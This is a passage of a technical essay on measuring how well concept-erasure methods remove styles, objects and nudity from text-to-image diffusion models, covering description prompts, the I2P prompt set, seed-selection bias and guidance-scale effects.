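### Keeping only the prompts that work

The second of three tests in Fuchi and Takagi's benchmark, EraseEval, uses prompts that hint at the concept. GPT-4o writes a prompt, such as "Lone oak, reaching into a swirling starry night of vibrant orange and yellow" for Van Gogh. The prompt is kept only if the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, generates an image that shows the concept. Otherwise GPT-4o tries again, up to five times. Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompts for four of their 18 concepts by hand, presumably because these attempts failed, and took those for three celebrities from another collection, ImplicitBench.

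The score measures how similar the erased model's image is to the base model's, so it isn't a residual rate. Higher is better, and the score drops to zero if automatic checks still detect the concept. The corresponding score for name prompts compares captions of the images instead. Two quite different pictures can have almost the same caption, so the two scores are hard to compare directly.

For art styles, the difference is still too large to dismiss. The 11 methods average between 0.93 and 0.98 on names and between 0.18 and 0.58 on descriptions. SDD has the highest average on descriptions, but it badly damages the model's other images. The next best method, Receler, averages 0.42. For Van Gogh, seven of the 11 methods score zero, meaning the checks found his style in every image, though there were only five images per prompt.

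Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, is the exception, with scores from 0.55 to 0.92. His style may be easier to erase, or it may never have been in the base model's images. A score of 0.92 means that the erased model's images look almost the same as the base model's, yet the checks don't find his style in them. His prompt is one of the four written by hand, and a base rate for it, meaning how often the checks find his style in the base model's images, would show which explanation is right.

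Tests that describe celebrities without naming them can also be informative if the prompts are better. ESD scores 0.97 for Donald Trump when prompts name him and zero when they describe him, and CA does almost as badly. EMMA's results don't show this failure, since ESD averages 99.2% there on short descriptions.

### Narrower words and broader categories

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, EraseBench, that groups several kinds of rewording under the label "paraphrase". The paraphrases for "cat" include "kitten" and "tabby", those for "dog" include the breeds "beagle" and "poodle", and those for "koala" include "eucalyptus bear climber". For artists, the paraphrase describes their style. People removed from the benchmark any concepts that image generators consistently failed to draw. CLIP served as the detector.

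The average residual rate rises in every case here:

| Model | Objects, name | Objects, paraphrase | Artists, name | Artists, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (base rate) | 86.5% | 90.2% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 61.9% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 21.1% | 52.2% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 20.2% | 36.7% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 8.7% | 45.3% |

These base rates rise when the prompts leave out the name, so the base model's trouble with the prompts can't explain the weaker results. For artists, ESD's relative residual rises from 21% to 77%.

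UCE came first on EMMA's descriptions of objects but last on EraseBench's paraphrases of them. Most of EraseBench's object paraphrases are names of breeds and species, so the two tests use different kinds of prompts. Amara and colleagues also had methods replace the target with an empty concept, while EMMA's version of UCE used a broader one, such as "animal". Either difference could affect the ranking, so a claim that UCE is "robust to descriptions" needs to specify the version of UCE and the type of description tested.

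The results for described styles are even harder to reconcile. The base model shows the right style in 80.7% of images in EraseBench and in 10.9% to 18.6% in EMMA. EraseBench's Van Gogh description names Post-Impressionism, which gives the model more help. EMMA's detector also has to pick the artist from 129 style classes, which is hard when several painters worked in similar styles.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, test the erasure of whole categories. For instance, they erase "vehicle" and then prompt for a car or a red car. Their benchmark, SEE, sorts 79 objects into 11 categories and combines each object with optional sizes, colours and materials, giving 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Each model generates four images per prompt.

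Erasing a category had very little effect on its members. With "vehicle" erased, CLIP still detected vehicles in 91.6% to 95.4% of images across six methods, compared with 95.7% for the base model. In seven of the 11 categories (eight, according to the paper's text), every method stayed above 80%. The largest reduction, by MACE on kitchen items, still left 62% of the original behaviour.

Saha and colleagues also erased individual objects and then prompted for them with added attributes, as in "red bird". These prompts still name the object. Six methods left the object in 23% to 34% of images, and failures became more common as the prompts moved further from the plain name. Extra words alone can weaken an erasure, so an erasure may fail on a long description both because of the added words and because the name is missing.

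### Was the erasure supposed to cover this?

A developer could reply that some of these prompts describe things the erasure was never meant to remove. Someone who erases Van Gogh may want to stop imitations sold under his name but have no objection to sunflowers in thick paint, since no one owns Post-Impressionism. By that standard, the model behaves correctly when it produces a similar style from a prompt that never mentions him.

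EraseBench shows how hard it is to separate paraphrases of an erased concept from related concepts that the model should keep. Amara and colleagues expect a model that has erased Van Gogh's style to stop responding to a description of it as Post-Impressionist, but to keep producing the styles of Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard, who were also Post-Impressionists. When the target is "bear", they count a polar bear as a paraphrase that the model should stop generating and a panda as a different animal that it should still generate, although pandas are bears.

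Saha and colleagues take the strict view that erasing a concept should also erase every narrower concept it covers, so a model with "vehicle" erased should no longer draw cars. This follows from the meaning of the word, and it makes sense if the aim is a model that can't draw vehicles. But someone who erased only a broad word may have wanted a narrower change, and the tested methods aren't claimed to erase every concept a word covers.

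The reply is strongest for styles and broad categories, but I find it weak for particular objects, people and unsafe content. A sentence about a loyal companion with a wagging tail is a request for a dog, even without the word "dog", and a developer who erases nudity presumably cares about the pictures, whichever words produced them. The strength of the reply depends on the purpose of the erasure, which the developer should state before anyone sees the results.

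### Building a set of description prompts

A tester can avoid most of these problems by building the set in this order:

1. Write down what the erasure should cover. For "bear", the list should settle whether polar bears and pandas count. Borderline cases can go in a separate group with their own residual rate.

2. Generate more prompts than the test needs, with a language model and a separate request for each kind of wording. Ask for features that would be visible in a picture and leave out biography and reputation. A text search can then remove any prompt that still contains the name. Leave prompts that an algorithm has optimised against the erased model to a separate test.

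3. Have people read the prompts and write down what they expect to see, without a list of choices. Discard a prompt if they expect something else, and move it to the borderline group if they name something broader, such as "an Impressionist painting".

4. Run every remaining prompt on the base model with a few seeds, and keep those that show the concept often enough. Choose the cut-off in advance, repeat this step for each new base model and report how many prompts fail.

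5. Measure the base rate again with new seeds, and use those same new seeds for the erased model. Suppose that a prompt shows the concept half the time, and the rule is to keep prompts that succeed with at least four of five seeds. About 19% of such prompts will pass by luck, with an average success rate of 83% on the screening seeds. An edit that reshuffles the images without removing anything would still show the concept in 50% of them. Against a base rate of 83%, it would seem to have removed two-fifths of the concept.

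6. Publish the prompts, and report the base rate, residual rate and relative residual separately for synonyms, paraphrases, short descriptions and long descriptions. EMMA's object results show why a single average won't do: MACE is ahead on synonyms and UCE on descriptions, so the mix of prompts could decide which method wins.

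## Prompts written by real users

Real users often write prompts that differ from both templates, which use the same few words for every concept, and the tidy sentences of a language model. One prompt in a public collection begins "sad prisoner holding ipad, prison cell" and goes on to list a frustrated expression, a dark mood, hopelessness and the style of the comic artist Frank Miller. Testing with such prompts covers wording that a tester would be unlikely to invent.

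Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that an image generator can produce unsafe content even when the prompt doesn't mention it. To find such cases, they built Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that has become the usual set for testing the erasure of unsafe content. Gandikota and colleagues used these prompts for the nudity counts they reported for ESD and UCE.

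### What I2P contains

The prompts come from Lexica, a website that displays generated images next to the prompts that produced them. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Schramowski and colleagues searched Lexica for 26 words and phrases related to unsafe content, took the first 250 prompts for each and removed duplicates. Real users wrote the prompts, but the searches selected for unsafe content.

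Each prompt belongs to one or more of seven categories: sexual content, violence, self-harm, shocking content, illegal activity, harassment and hate. The dataset also records how often the prompt led to unsafe images. According to the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, two automatic classifiers made these judgements. One of them, Q16, detects many kinds of inappropriate image. The dataset lists the prisoner prompt under illegal activity and self-harm, and records 100% of its images as inappropriate and 0% as showing nudity. Many people would probably find a gloomy drawing of a prisoner harmless. Chen and colleagues reviewed I2P's labels by hand, found significant inconsistencies, and had three experts label a new set of images instead.

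I2P also stores a seed, a guidance scale, the image size and a link to the Lexica page for each prompt. In *i2p adversarial split*, a subset of about 1,100 prompts, the guidance scale runs from 2 to 240, although most erasure papers use 7.5 or a value close to it. The guidance scale column holds only whole numbers, so it can't record 7.5. Because I2P has no column for the sampler or the number of denoising steps, the stored seed alone isn't enough to recreate the picture on Lexica.

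Two papers can both report results on I2P but use different sampling settings, and so generate quite different images. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses the seeds and guidance scales stored with the I2P prompts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a guidance scale of 7.5 for every prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Either choice is reasonable if the paper states it and uses the same settings for the base model.

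### When there is little to erase

Chen and colleagues generated one image per I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their experts found nudity in 15.5% of the images, violence in 10.1%, horror in 20.7%, and at least one of the three in 41.0%. Gandikota and colleagues' automatic count of nudity for the same model comes to about 17% of the set, which roughly agrees with the experts' figure.

About 15% of the images contain nudity before erasure, so a rate of 8% afterward would mean that about half of the nudity remains.

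The problem is worse with some newer models. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) study few-step models, which produce an image in one to four denoising steps, and find them less safe than the slower models they imitate. With I2P prompts, three such models show nudity in only 4% to 6% of images. Ziv and Sharif found these prompts not explicit enough, so for their main nudity tests they drew 1,000 prompts at random from another set, NSFW-56k. With those prompts, the same three models show nudity in 23% to 33% of images.

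The results for one of them, FLUX Schnell, show how much the choice matters. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for newer generators, and SPEED is a refinement of UCE. The detector is NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts:

| Method | Residual rate, I2P | Relative residual, I2P | Residual rate, NSFW-56k sample | Relative residual, NSFW-56k sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (base rate) | 4.3% | – | 23.5% | – |
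| ESD | 2.7% | 62% | 17.9% | 76% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 77% | 18.2% | 78% |
| SPEED | 3.5% | 80% | 21.0% | 90% |
| EraseAnything | 4.0% | 93% | 16.1% | 68% |

Reported alone, EraseAnything's 4.0% on I2P could look like a near-complete success, even though the edit removed almost nothing that this test could detect. On the more explicit prompts, the same model does best of the four. Ziv and Sharif write that methods keep the same relative order on I2P. That is true of these four methods on the other two few-step models, but not on FLUX Schnell.

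Explicit prompts test whether users who ask for nudity still get it, while I2P includes prompts from users who get it without asking. For testing unrequested nudity, keeping I2P and generating more images is better than switching to a set with a higher base rate. Ziv and Sharif don't say who wrote the prompts in NSFW-56k, so their result shouldn't count as a test on user prompts.

Another way to raise the base rate is to keep only prompts from which the base model readily produces the unwanted content. Six-CD, a benchmark of concept removal methods, does this, calling them "effective prompts". This saves computation, but the remaining prompts are no longer a fair sample of the original set, and how they are chosen can distort the result.

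### Whole set, one category or the "top 60"

Many papers use only part of I2P. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests nudity erasure on the 931 prompts in I2P's nudity subset. Kil and colleagues take the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each of the seven categories, and use a vision-language model to judge the images.

Using a smaller set of prompts can change the score even if the erased model stays the same. Suppose an erased model produces one image with nudity for each of 100 prompts, all in the nudity subset. The residual rate is then 2.1% on the whole set and 10.7% on the subset. The relative residual would be the same on both if all of the base model's nudity also came from the subset. In practice, some of it comes from prompts in other categories, and an edit may work better or worse on those prompts.

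All four papers tested UCE on nudity with prompts from I2P:

| Test | Prompts | Base model | Base rate | UCE's relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 4,703 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 15.5% | 51% |
| Ziv and Sharif | 4,703 | FLUX Schnell | 4.3% | 77% |
| Grebe and colleagues | 931 | FLUX.1 dev | 20.2% | 93% |
| Kil and colleagues | 60 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28.3% | 118% |

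(Chen and colleagues' base rate comes from their human experts, and their relative residual from an automatic detector.)

This table doesn't reliably show whether UCE removes half of the nudity or makes it slightly worse. The 118% comes from only 60 images, of which 17 were clear violations before erasure and 20 after. The papers also use different detectors, and UCE has to edit different layers in FLUX than in Stable Diffusion. Even the two tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 differ in the number of steps and in what counts as a violation, so the choice of prompts can't explain the whole gap. The relative residual corrects for a low base rate, but not for these other differences between the four tests.

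Another problem with the "top 60" is that Q16 detects inappropriate images in general, so the highest-scoring prompts in the sexual category may not be the ones most likely to produce nudity. Kil and colleagues' judge found clear violations in only 28.3% of the base model's images in that category, compared with 85.0% for shocking content. An average over the seven categories therefore combines some that have a lot to remove with one that has fairly little.

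Results also depend on what the edit was meant to remove, which a label such as "ESD on I2P" would not show. When Chen and colleagues used ESD-u to erase 14 keywords at once, covering nudity, violence and horror, it removed 6% of the unsafe content on I2P. When they erased only "nudity", it removed 72% of the nudity on the same prompts.

### Prompts chosen because they failed

As with description prompts, screening user prompts on the base model can let some through by luck, which inflates the base rate. A tester might start with 1,000 prompts, of which 200 produce nudity 80% of the time and 800 produce it 10% of the time. If the tester generates one image from each and keeps the prompts whose image shows nudity, an average of 240 prompts will remain, 160 from the first group and 80 from the second.

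The base rate of these 240 prompts is 100% on the seed used to select them, because only prompts that produced nudity on that seed were kept. On a new seed, the first group should give 128 images with nudity and the second group 8, or 57% overall. Compared with the original 100%, an edit that has no effect would appear to remove 43% of the nudity.

Results for real prompts vary in this way from seed to seed. Ziv and Sharif generated five images for each of their 1,000 prompts. With FLUX.1 dev, 25.6% of the images showed nudity, but 55.7% of the prompts produced it at least once. Those prompts produced nudity in an average of 46% of their images, or 2.3 out of five. Because they were selected using these same images, the average would probably be lower on new seeds.

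Using the selection seed for both models doesn't solve the problem. The base model's rate is still 100%, and an edit that changes the composition of every picture, without specifically removing nudity, acts much like a new seed. The comparison then favors methods that alter the images a lot over methods that make small, precise changes. As with description prompts, the remedy is to use new seeds for both models.

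This applies to I2P's own labels too. Every prompt in *i2p adversarial split* is labelled "hard", and at least half of its recorded images were inappropriate. Some of these prompts will have reached that threshold by luck, and others because a classifier misjudged the images. Measuring a new base rate corrects for the luck, but it corrects for the misjudgements only if the new detector makes different mistakes. That is a good reason to select prompts with one detector and score the test with another, as Kil and colleagues do.

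### One edit on three prompt sets

Grebe and colleagues' method, GEM, trains the model to move towards a harmless replacement prompt and away from the target concept. They tested it on FLUX.1 dev with several prompt sets and one nudity detector, so their results offer a cleaner comparison of prompts than numbers from separate papers.

Of the three relevant sets, only the nudity subset of I2P is known to consist of prompts by ordinary users. T2I-RP is the pornography part of the larger benchmark T2I-RiskyPrompt, and Grebe and colleagues don't say who wrote its prompts. The third set, "Basic", consists of ten templates, such as "a photo of" and "selfie photo of", each completed with "naked person" and run with ten seeds. The paper calls these templates "user-style", but they are name prompts written for the test.

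The table gives residual rates, with relative residuals in brackets. EraseFlow is the strongest earlier method in the paper:

| Model | I2P subset | T2I-RP | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev (base rate) | 20.2% | 51.6% | 77% |
| GEM, weaker setting | 12.8% (63%) | 33.8% (66%) | 59% (77%) |
| GEM, main setting | 6.8% (34%) | 19.6% (38%) | 10% (13%) |
| EraseFlow | 9.8% (48%) | 36.7% (71%) | 42% (55%) |
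| CA | 12.4% (62%) | 32.8% (64%) | 53% (69%) |

With the weaker setting, the rate falls by 7 percentage points on I2P and by 18 on each of the other two sets, so the edit seems to have the least effect on I2P. But as a share of the base rate, the fall is about 37% on I2P, 23% on Basic and 34% on the remaining set, which makes the effect smallest on Basic. A paper that tested only one set and reported only the fall in points could give either impression.

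The small differences here don't mean much. Another ablation in the same paper lists the same weaker setting with residual rates of 13.4%, 36.9% and 67%, which would make the relative falls 34%, 28% and 13%. Grebe and colleagues don't explain why the two listings differ, but separate training runs are a likely reason. The gap between 37% and 34% is no larger than the change between the two listings, while the smaller fall on Basic appears in both.

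The main setting reverses the order, removing 87% of the nudity on Basic but only 62% to 66% on the other two sets. This may be because a strong edit suppresses direct requests, which are close to the word "nudity" that GEM was trained to erase, much more than indirect ones. If so, templates would make a strong edit look more complete than it is. The choice of set can also change which method does better. EraseFlow beats CA on I2P and Basic but loses to it on T2I-RP.

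### Explicit and indirect requests

It is tempting to sort prompts by how offensive they sound and expect the worst ones to give the most unsafe images. Chen and colleagues checked this with Perspective, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. They compared I2P with three other sets:

- 4chan: 500 sentences from a message board known for toxic posts. Real people wrote these, but not as requests for pictures. An earlier project chose posts that were built like image captions and toxic.
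- Lexica: 404 prompts from the same website as I2P, found with 34 search terms based on a list of content that OpenAI's image generator doesn't allow.
- Template: 30 phrases in one fixed sentence.

The 4chan sentences all score above 0.8 for toxicity, yet they produced the smallest share of unsafe images, 23.1%. They often express opinions and contain little that a model could draw. I2P prompts produced unsafe images 41.0% of the time, although only 1.5% of them score 0.5 or more. A mild description can imply something unsafe without an offensive word. A filter that blocked every prompt scoring 0.5 or more would stop only about 71 of I2P's 4,703 prompts.

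Does erasure also work differently on the two kinds of request? Chen and colleagues' tables don't separate explicit prompts from implicit ones, but the four sets allow a rough comparison. I2P and Lexica mostly contain milder wording, 4chan is openly offensive, and Template uses explicit phrases. These are the relative residuals for nudity after erasing the single word "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. AU (short for AdvUnlearn) retrains the text encoder against prompts designed to bring the concept back:

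| Method | I2P | Lexica | 4chan | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 52% | 51% | 25% | 33% |
| ESD-u | 28% | 29% | 15% | 22% |
| UCE | 51% | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| AU | 18% | 16% | 21% | 25% |

ESD-x leaves about twice as much nudity on I2P and Lexica as on 4chan. This fits its design, since the milder prompts in I2P and Lexica contain fewer of the words it targets. ESD-u shows a similar gap but leaves less nudity overall. UCE shows no clear pattern, although, like ESD-x, it edits only the cross-attention layers. AU does slightly better on the two milder sets.

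The comparison is rough because the sets differ in prompt length and number of prompts as well as tone. The 4chan sentences average 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the I2P prompts 20, so an offensive word makes up more of a 4chan prompt. Template has only 30 prompts. A cleaner test would use an open and an indirect version of each request, both confirmed to produce the concept in the base model.

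The results still show that a ranking from one kind of prompt may not hold for another. In the test that erased 14 keywords at once, AU removed 75% of the unsafe content on Lexica prompts, while SalUn, which retrains the weights most involved in unsafe images, removed 47%. On 4chan prompts, SalUn removed 78% and AU removed 60%.

### What user prompts leave out

User prompts become outdated. I2P comes from the early days of Stable Diffusion, when people often wrote lists of keywords like those in the prisoner prompt. Users of newer generators may well write differently, partly because these models follow long sentences better. The low rate of nudity that Ziv and Sharif found could come from the newer models, from prompts that no longer suit them or from the choice of detector. Running old and new user prompts on the same model would help separate these causes.

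Any collection of prompts also reflects the people who wrote them. I2P contains prompts by users of one website, found through a search for unsafe content. People who keep their prompts private, write in other languages or use a company's app may ask for different things. The 4chan set comes from an even narrower community, whose members weren't trying to make pictures.

A set like I2P contains almost no suitable prompts for most objects and artists, such as cassette players or a little-known painter. A prompt may happen to mention Frank Miller, but the set wasn't collected to cover his work. It is worth searching larger public logs of user prompts for the concept's name, though this will miss prompts that describe the concept without naming it. For a rare concept, the search may return only a handful of prompts, perhaps all from the same user. The tester will then have to rely on templates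 and written descriptions for most of the test and report the few user prompts separately.

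## Setting the guidance scale

Once the prompts are ready, the tester has to choose how strongly the model follows them. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt (the conditional prediction) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional prediction). Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference between the two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

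$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + g\,\big[\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here *c* is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and *g* is the guidance scale. At a scale of 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the result is the conditional prediction. At 7.5 the result is in the same direction from the unconditional prediction as the conditional prediction, but 7.5 times as far away.

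### What the formula implies after erasure

ESD changes that direction. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), it trains the erased model's conditional prediction to match this target, where *c* is now the target concept:

$$\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(c) \;\rightarrow\; \epsilon_{\text{base}}(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{base}}(c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same difference as in the guidance formula, but here it is subtracted. The negative strength η sets how far the target lies on the opposite side from the concept.

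The next few steps are a derivation, not a measurement. Write δ for the bracket, and suppose that training succeeds fully and leaves the unconditional prediction unchanged. Putting ESD's target into the guidance formula gives

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{erased}} = \epsilon_{\text{base}}(\varnothing) - g\,\eta\,\delta$$

When the negative strength is 1, a guidance scale of 7.5 pushes the picture 7.5 times as far from the concept as a scale of 1 does.

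Now suppose that the edit only weakens the concept, so that a fraction *r* of the original difference remains. The guided prediction becomes the unconditional one plus *gr*δ, which is what the base model would predict at a scale of *gr*. The table shows this equivalent scale for four edits:

| What the edit leaves | Scale 1 | Scale 3.5 | Scale 7.5 | Scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal (*r* = −1) | −1 | −3.5 | −7.5 | −15 |
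| Nothing (*r* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth (*r* = 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Half (*r* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

An edit that removes nine-tenths of the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt looks thorough at a guidance scale of 1. At 15, the remaining tenth becomes 1.5 times the original difference, so the concept gets a stronger push than in the base model at a scale of 1. Raising the scale can expose the concept if the remaining difference points toward it, or hide it if the difference points away.

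CA and UCE map the target concept to a replacement instead of reversing the guidance toward it. If the replacement is close to the target, such as "animal" for "cat", guidance probably still pushes the image partly toward the target.

In a real edit, what remains may not lie exactly along δ, and it can vary with the prompt's wording and from step to step. A prompt that names the concept might trigger the reversal, while guidance from a prompt that describes it still points weakly towards the concept. Raising the scale could then push the same erased model's images away from the concept on the first prompt and towards it on the second.

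Both assumptions behind the full reversal, that training reaches its target and that the unconditional prediction stays the same, are also doubtful. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that the toxicity of ESD's images stops falling at a certain level even with further training, so training may not reach its target. The unconditional prediction comes from the same network as the conditional one, so an edit can easily shift it too. If it moved as far from the concept as the conditional prediction did, the difference between the two would vanish and the scale would have no effect.

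The unconditional prediction can also reproduce the concept without the prompt, because it depends on the unfinished picture. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "naked woman" and dropped the prompt after only five of 50 steps, the model could still produce explicit nudity. They therefore deliberately edit the unconditional prediction. Their method removes 96.5% of the nude regions that the detector finds in the base model's images, compared with 92.2% without this edit.

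### What a measured sweep found

Running one erased model at several guidance scales would test the derivation. There seem to be no published sweeps of this kind on models with edited weights, so nobody knows how often a higher scale hides or exposes the concept in practice.

The closest measurement comes from Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024), in *SafeCFG*. Their method leaves the weights alone and acts during generation. It replaces the unconditional prediction with one based on a filtered version of the prompt, which is meant to reverse the guidance on harmful prompts and leave it nearly unchanged on others. They compared it with ordinary guidance at seven scales, using I2P prompts and NudeNet:

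| Scale in the paper | Scale in the formula above | Ordinary guidance | SafeCFG | SafeCFG's rate relative to ordinary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| 3.0 | 4 | 53% | 6% | 11% |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 51% | 7% | 14% |
| 6.0 | 7 | 56% | 5% | 9% |
| 7.5 | 8.5 | 61% | 4% | 7% |
| 9.0 | 10 | 60% | 4% | 7% |

(The scales differ by 1 because the paper's formula multiplies the difference by one plus the scale. The two methods should then agree at 0, as they do.)

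With ordinary guidance, the share of images with nudity rises more than fivefold as the scale increases, with most of the rise at the lower scales. The share with violence rises only from 39% to 45%, so the scale affects some concepts more than others. With SafeCFG, the nudity rate falls as the scale increases, as the derivation predicts for a reversed direction. This supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that ESD's training achieves such a reversal.

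Much of the fall in the last column comes from the rise in the base rate. If SafeCFG's rate had stayed at 11% throughout, its relative rate would still have dropped from 100% to 18% at the paper's scale of 7.5. A tester who ran the base model only once and compared every result with that run would miss this.

The rates in the base model's column also suggest that, with a positive remainder, the same edit could look quite good at one scale and poor at another. Suppose an edit leaves half of the difference. Under the assumptions above, the erased model at a scale of 2 would behave like the base model at 1, with nudity in about 11% of images. At 7.5 it would behave like the base model at 3.75, where the rate is about 50%.

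A higher scale can also affect content that the model should keep. When Pan and colleagues used SafeCFG to remove the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, raising the scale increased the LPIPS score, which measures visual difference from the unedited image, from 0.397 to 0.537 for Van Gogh images. It also increased the score for images in other artists' styles, from 0.269 to 0.348.

### Other settings with similar names

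Erasure papers use "guidance scale" and "strength" for several quantities other than the scale used to generate test images. A sweep of one of those quantities gives little information about that scale.

- **Negative strength in training.** This is η in ESD's target. Pan and colleagues list three ESD models for nudity, labelled u1, u3 and u10, apparently after their negative strengths. At a fixed generation scale of 7.5, they show nudity in 16%, 12% and 8% of images. Image quality gets steadily worse. *Obliviate* (2026) reports much the same trade-off for generators that build a picture piece by piece, although the best strength varies between models.
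- **Guidance for training images.** ESD-style training needs unfinished pictures, and making them involves a guidance scale as well. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 3.0 for ESD, with a negative strength of 1.0. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, use 9 for their own method.
- **Erase scale.** This is a setting in UCE's calculation. The continual-erasure paper sets it to 1.0, while *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses 30 for nudity on a FLUX model and 100 in its other tests.
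- **Safety scale.** Some methods subtract a separate term for the unwanted concept during generation. Kil and colleagues write this term with its own multiplier, so a tester can hold it fixed while changing the guidance scale. In *ScaleErasure* (2026) the two are equal by design, and a sweep of the guidance scale would also change the strength of the erasure.
- **Mixing weight.** UnGuide combines the guided predictions of the base and erased models, and Polowczyk and colleagues call the weight between them a guidance scale too. For prompts that contain the target concept, they set it to −1, which gives twice the erased model's prediction minus the base model's. Under the assumptions of the derivation, this turns a remainder of 0.1 into −0.8, so raising the ordinary scale would now suppress the concept.

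### Why 7.5 doesn't carry over to newer models

Common software for Stable Diffusion 1.x uses a guidance scale of 7.5 by default, and later papers keep it so that their results are comparable. Weng and colleagues use it throughout their benchmark. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) takes its settings, including 7.5, from earlier work for the same reason. The value is reasonable as a shared setting, but there is no reason specific to erasure to prefer it.

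Newer models have different default guidance scales, and some use the scale differently. Ziv and Sharif use 3.5 for both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX Dev. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still combines two predictions with the formula above. FLUX Dev was trained to imitate the formula's result, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and produces the guided prediction in a single pass. After an edit, the formula can't predict how the network will respond to that input, so the effect has to be measured.

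Two few-step models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, have no guidance scale to set. They were trained to reproduce guided images directly, so a particular amount of guidance, which their developers haven't disclosed, is built into their weights.

Built-in guidance also affects erasure itself. Ziv and Sharif measured the direction that ESD relies on, the difference between the predictions for "nudity" and for an empty prompt. They added noise to real photographs, gave the same noisy images to each model, and compared the few-step models with slower ones from the same family. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

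| Few-step model | Compared with | Cosine similarity | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2 to 3.9 times as large |
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2 to 5 times as large |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 times as large |

FLUX SCFM is a few-step model that Ziv and Sharif made from FLUX Dev with lighter training, and it still takes the guidance scale as an input. The 0.07 for FLUX Schnell is harder to interpret because nobody outside the company knows which model Schnell was trained to imitate. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing Schnell with the wrong model.

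There is good evidence that guidance causes the enlargement. When Ziv and Sharif raised FLUX Dev's guidance input from 1.0 to 3.5, the difference grew by a factor of 3.6. On FLUX SCFM, going from 1.0 to 5.0 increased it by a factor of 4.8. Both figures are close to what the formula predicts for a model that has learned to imitate it. But the same change on FLUX Dev barely altered the similarity between its direction and FLUX Schnell's, from 0.055 to 0.068. So guidance alone doesn't seem to explain the rotation, and other effects of few-step training may matter more.

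A negative strength of 1 therefore produces a different edit on these models. ESD's target subtracts a larger difference, and on the heavily trained few-step models that difference also has a different direction.

Ziv and Sharif lowered the guidance scale for erasure training from 3.5 to 1.0, using EraseAnything on FLUX Dev, and generated all test images at 3.5. The residual rate for nudity rose from 8.2% to 13.8%, against a base rate of 25.6%, and image quality hardly changed. FLUX SCFM gave a similar result. It may help to train at the scale that people will later use, but the test doesn't show what happens when a user picks another value.

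### Running a small sweep

Three or four guidance scales are enough to show whether the result depends on this setting. One should be the default in the product or software where people will use the erased model, and the tester should choose it as the scale for the main result before generating any images. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a sensible set would be 1, 3, 7.5 and 12. The scales stored with I2P prompts show that some users go far beyond the default, so tests of a model with downloadable weights should include at least one high value.

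Tests should use the same prompts and seeds at every guidance scale, and run both the base and edited models at each one. With 50 prompts, four seeds and four scales, the two models produce 1,600 images in total. Suppose the edited model's residual rate rises from 10% at a scale of 3 to 20% at 7.5, while the base model's rate rises from 40% to 80%. The edited model then produces the concept a quarter as often as the base model at both scales, but its users still get the unwanted image twice as often at 7.5 as at 3. The report should therefore include both the residual rate and the base rate at each scale.

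Inspecting the images from the highest scale can also help, because strong guidance can distort a picture until the detector no longer recognises the concept. The resulting drop in the detection rate would look like better erasure. A similar drop for the base model would be a warning sign, though the erased model's images may break down at a lower scale than the base model's.

On FLUX Dev, the tester can vary the guidance input in the same way, including 3.5 as one of the values, and should also state the value used during erasure. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell, the report should state that guidance is built in, and the settings table should not list a scale such as 7.5, because none was applied.

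## Choosing the sampler and the number of denoising steps

Changing the sampler or the number of denoising steps can change the image even when the prompt, seed and guidance scale stay the same. Both settings are easy to overlook because most software sets them by default.

### Where the noise comes in

DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit models) is a common sampler for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each step, it first estimates the finished picture from the current one:

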